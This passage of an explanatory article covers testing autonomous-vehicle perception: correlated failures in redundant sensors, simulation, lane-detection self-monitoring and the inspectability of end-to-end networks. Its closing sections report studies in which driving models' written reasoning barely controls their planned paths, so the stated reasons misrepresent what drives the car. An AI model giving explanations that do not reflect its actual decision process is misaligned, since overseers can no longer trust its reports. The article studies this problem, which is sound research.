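Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in 1 image out of 1,000, and the car records 20 images of her while it still has room to stop. If the misses were unrelated, the chance of missing her in all 20 would be 10⁻⁶⁰. But if the same cause, such as her dark coat blending into a hedge, made the software miss her in every image, the chance would still be 1 in 1,000. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that images are closely related until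 the car has moved about a metre, and barely related after 10 metres. A dark coat against a hedge could cause misses over a longer distance.

Image tests also tend to count missing a pedestrian far down a side street the same as missing one in the car's lane. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a sensing failure matters only if it could lead to a safety incident. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash. That seems too narrow, since it would leave out a failure to detect a pedestrian who then jumped clear. A better measure would be how often the software fails to detect someone in the car's path until it is too late to stop, with separate figures for night and rain.

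By the rule of three, testing a whole car against the human death rate would take 5.5 million hours of driving without a death, or almost 19 years for a hundred cars driving eight hours a day. Accidents are easier to test for because they are more common. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) puts the rate for an average German driver at about one per 100,000 hours. The same fleet could show that its rate is lower by driving for just over a year without an accident.

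Gottschalk and colleagues estimated what it would take to test perception directly, using images that people had labelled. They required the car to be at least ten times safer than a human driver. Even with their most favourable assumptions, the test would need 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

### Do different sensors fail together?

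Companies can avoid much of this testing if a car has two separate ways of detecting the same object. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar-radar channel each miss 1 object in 10,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same object only once in 100 million cases. Gottschalk and colleagues give an approximate formula for misses that are related:

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

Here p is the miss rate of each channel, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. When misses are this rare, ρ is roughly the fraction of one channel's misses that share a cause with the other's. If that fraction is 1 per cent, both channels miss the same object about once in a million objects, 100 times as often as if their misses were independent.

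| Correlation between misses | Both channels miss about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.58 | 1 in 17,000 |

The last row uses a correlation from an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, who trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Training them on different images reduced it to 0.58, while changing the design of the network made almost no difference. In another experiment, networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions shared fewer errors, but still too many to count as independent. These experiments show that separately trained networks can still share many errors, but they can't show how often a real camera and lidar fail together.

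A perception process unlike ours can therefore be an advantage. A second channel that makes the same errors as the first adds no protection, however accurate it is. Likewise, a person supervising driver assistance can't correct errors that she would make too. In the earlier example, the driver shared only 15 of the car's 50 errors, so she could have corrected the other 35 if she was watching the road.

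Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes the company's two-channel system. One channel uses only cameras, the other uses only radar and lidar, and each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. The company has built a development car that drives on each channel alone. It says testing the channels separately takes tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data first.

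Mobileye multiplies the two channels' miss rates, which is roughly right if the channels fail independently. Two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would then both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But if 1 per cent of failures had a shared cause, both would fail about once in a million hours, so Mobileye would need to prove that the channels are independent. The two development cars show that each channel can drive, but not that the channels fail at different times.

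Using data alone to prove that the two channels fail independently would take about as much testing as the two-channel design is supposed to save. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, a company aiming for one joint miss in 100 million cases would need about 270 million cases to show that the correlation between the channels' misses was low enough, and 300 million to test the pair directly.

Knowing how the sensors work can make up for some of the missing data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight blinding a camera while radar continues to measure distance. But it warns that software faults can delay or freeze data from several sensors, and that calibration errors can shift their measurements while each sensor still appears to work normally. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*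 (2024) cites a hazard analysis in which reflective and transparent objects caused problems for both cameras and lidar.

Strong light can also affect both. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), safety violations became much more frequent when strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time. This is a reason to include radar in the second channel, as Mobileye does. *The Safety Shell* (2023) simulated faults that affected two channels at once, and collisions increased in several designs with a backup.

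*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) looks for objects that a camera detector and a lidar detector disagree about, which can show engineers where one detector is weak. The most dangerous cases are objects that both detectors miss. Comparing the detectors can't reveal these, so engineers need another source, such as people labelling the scene.

A car also needs a rule for what to do when its channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either of two channels detects something, it will respond to the false alarms of both. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, described in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), switches to a safe fallback path when at least two separate sensor channels indicate danger. If three independent channels each had a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, requiring two to agree would give about 1 miss in 33 million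 and 3 false alarms in a million. Braking whenever either of two such channels detected something would give fewer misses, 1 in 100 million, but about 2,000 false alarms in a million.

A second channel is of little use for some tasks. Lala points out that using different sensors works well for detecting an object but less well for classifying it, which is the step that relies most on AI. Lidar can confirm that something is in the road, but not that a traffic light is red.

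### Simulating rare events

Engineers can simulate a car cutting across three freeway lanes thousands of times, rather than wait for it to happen in front of a test vehicle. Waymo found that replaying recorded traffic was not enough, because the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the robotaxi does. In its "closed-loop" simulations, the other cars react, so if the robotaxi brakes, the car behind it brakes too. Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles, and a separate AI program searches them for bad driving.

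Simulation can show how often a car fails in a given situation, but only records from real roads can show how often that situation occurs. Suppose the car crashes in 20 of 10,000 simulations of another car cutting in front of it, and engineers estimate that such a cut-in happens once in a million miles. They would then expect one crash of this kind every 500 million miles. If these cut-ins are ten times as common as the engineers think, the crash rate is ten times higher.

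The simulated cut-ins also have to resemble real ones. A program may draw rain that looks convincing to an engineer but lacks the smears and reflections that confuse a real camera. Engineers can check for this by simulating situations they have already recorded on the road and comparing the software's errors in the two. They can't do this for situations nobody has recorded. Waymo says there is no substitute for driving without a person in the car, because human supervisors and simulations can hide the unexpected.

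### Can a car tell when it can't see?

A car doesn't have to perceive well in every situation if it can detect that its perception is failing and slow down. NHTSA, which is investigating Tesla's driver assistance in fog and glare, suspects that this self-monitoring failed. An October 2026 study suggests that the problem isn't confined to Tesla.

In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined lane-keeping assistance, which steers a car back towards the middle of its lane and shows on the dashboard whether it has detected the lane lines. They analysed about 11 hours (39,800 seconds) of difficult driving in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. For each second, they had the dashboard status, the driver's steering effort, and the confidence of a separate windscreen camera system tracking the same lines.

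Nobody could say for certain when the lines were too hard to detect, so the researchers borrowed a statistical method from medicine that estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often they agree. They estimated that detection was degraded in 13 per cent of the seconds. The dashboard reported only 47 per cent of those (95 per cent interval 34 to 62), while the separate camera system had low confidence in 80 per cent. The dashboard figure was 79 per cent for Honda, 46 for Toyota and 44 for Hyundai.

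The warnings were often wrong too. Only 30 per cent of the "not detected" reports came when detection was degraded. Toyota's cars gave that report 31 per cent of the time on clear markings but 21 per cent of the time on faded ones. The dashboard never reported a problem in half of the periods when the separate system's confidence stayed low for two seconds or more.

In most of the seconds when the dashboard did not show the separate system's low confidence, the driver was already steering, usually round a sharp bend. But about 48 times per hour of driving, this happened while the car was steering. In 46 per cent of these cases, the car's position shifted by more than half a metre within three seconds, compared with 6 per cent when both systems registered the lines as visible. After the researchers adjusted for speed, bends and car model, the car's position still varied about 60 per cent more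 in these cases.

This is good evidence that a driver shouldn't take a normal display as proof that the car has detected the lane, but weaker evidence about what the cars perceived. The statistical result closely follows the confidence of the separate camera, which may have struggled with lines the car's own system detected well. The same camera also measured the car's position, and its readings are noisier when its confidence is low. Yang and colleagues found a similar difference on clear markings and in daylight, which suggests that noise doesn't explain the whole difference.

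A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its monitor has to change how the car drives. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car with a monitor that can switch from AI-based perception to a separate path that uses no AI. Such a monitor can react to a dirty lens or conflicting sensor readings, but it is less likely to catch a network that makes an error with high confidence. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between two networks' errors was close to 1 on the letters where their confidence was highest, so neither network would have been much use for checking the other on those letters.

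### Should engineers be able to inspect each step?

When a system has separate modules, investigators can read what each one passed to the next. This let the NTSB list, second by second, how Uber's system changed its classification of the pedestrian, and it let Uber see what to repair. A network that turns images directly into steering may contain no such classifications to read.

Waymo gives this as a reason to avoid a pure end-to-end design, and considers it essential to have a separate check on each proposed path. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a similar idea in simulation by adding a fallback layer that could overrule a learned planner. Collisions fell by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5 per cent.

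A check on the path can only be as reliable as the information it uses. Uber's software predicted that the pedestrian would not cross, so a check that used that prediction would have approved the path that killed her. Waymo's check would need its own way of detecting people to catch an error like that, and the company doesn't explain in its ten lessons how separate the check's perception is. The check also uses AI, so it needs testing too.

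Developers of end-to-end systems see intermediate steps as a weakness because these steps can lose details such as a cyclist's glance over her shoulder. A single network can learn which details matter. Wayve, a London company that trains such networks, argues that they can adapt to new cities without hand-written rules for each one.

Tesla relies on the size of its fleet to correct the network's mistakes. Miller describes what Karpathy called a "data engine", in which Tesla finds situations that its software handles badly, collects similar examples from customers' cars, retrains the network and sends the new version to the fleet. This can repair a fault without anyone knowing which part of the network caused it. But engineers still have to discover the fault first, and without intermediate steps to inspect, it is harder to tell whether retraining removed the cause or only improved how the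 network handles the examples they collected.

Many end-to-end systems keep an internal list of objects, which gives engineers a partial check because they can compare the list with the real scene. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the system has a fault. Even if she is listed, engineers still have to check that the car uses the list when it decides where to go.

### Do a model's reasons explain its driving?

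Some newer models write an explanation, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", before they choose a path. This seems to solve the problem of inspection, and it would appeal to supporters of the process view because a driver might give the same reasons. Researchers have begun to test whether the explanations affect the driving.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a driving model on about 50,000 examples, withholding different information from each. In a simulated driving test, the version with images and written reasoning scored 92.4, one without reasoning scored 92.6, and one with neither scored 92.5. But a version with both that lacked data on the car's own motion and route scored only 79.2. The models were mostly continuing the path the car was already on.

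The blind model's score also reflects weaknesses in the test. The test covered only three seconds of driving, and the other vehicles didn't react to the car, so continuing straight ahead often worked. In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the team mirrored the record of the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned path reversed too, but in every case the team inspected, the written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction.

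In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four existing models by editing their reasoning and measuring how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded most strongly. Reversing its stated decision moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth as far as blanking out the cameras did.

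Another test compared each model's stated direction with its path. In the 155 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5's output included a move left or right, its path ended on that side only 71 times, about what chance would give. The test may be somewhat unfair, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset.

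Yet on the same data, reversing AutoVLA's stated decision moved its path by an average of only about 20 centimetres, and substituting a different decision from another scene moved it by about 1 centimetre. Deleting the reasoning moved it by 45 centimetres. Because the explanations usually described the path correctly, an engineer who only compared the two would have concluded that the explanations accounted for the driving, but the path depended only weakly on their content.

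These are research models, and neither team tested the software in Waymo's or Tesla's taxis. But their method would work on any design, because it changes one thing and measures the response. Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the camera images. The models' stated reasons no longer included those objects, but their new paths didn't always match their new reasons. Engineers could test a robotaxi's software this way by removing a cyclist from a recorded scene and checking whether the car's path still leaves room for her. If it does, something other than the cyclist was controlling the path.
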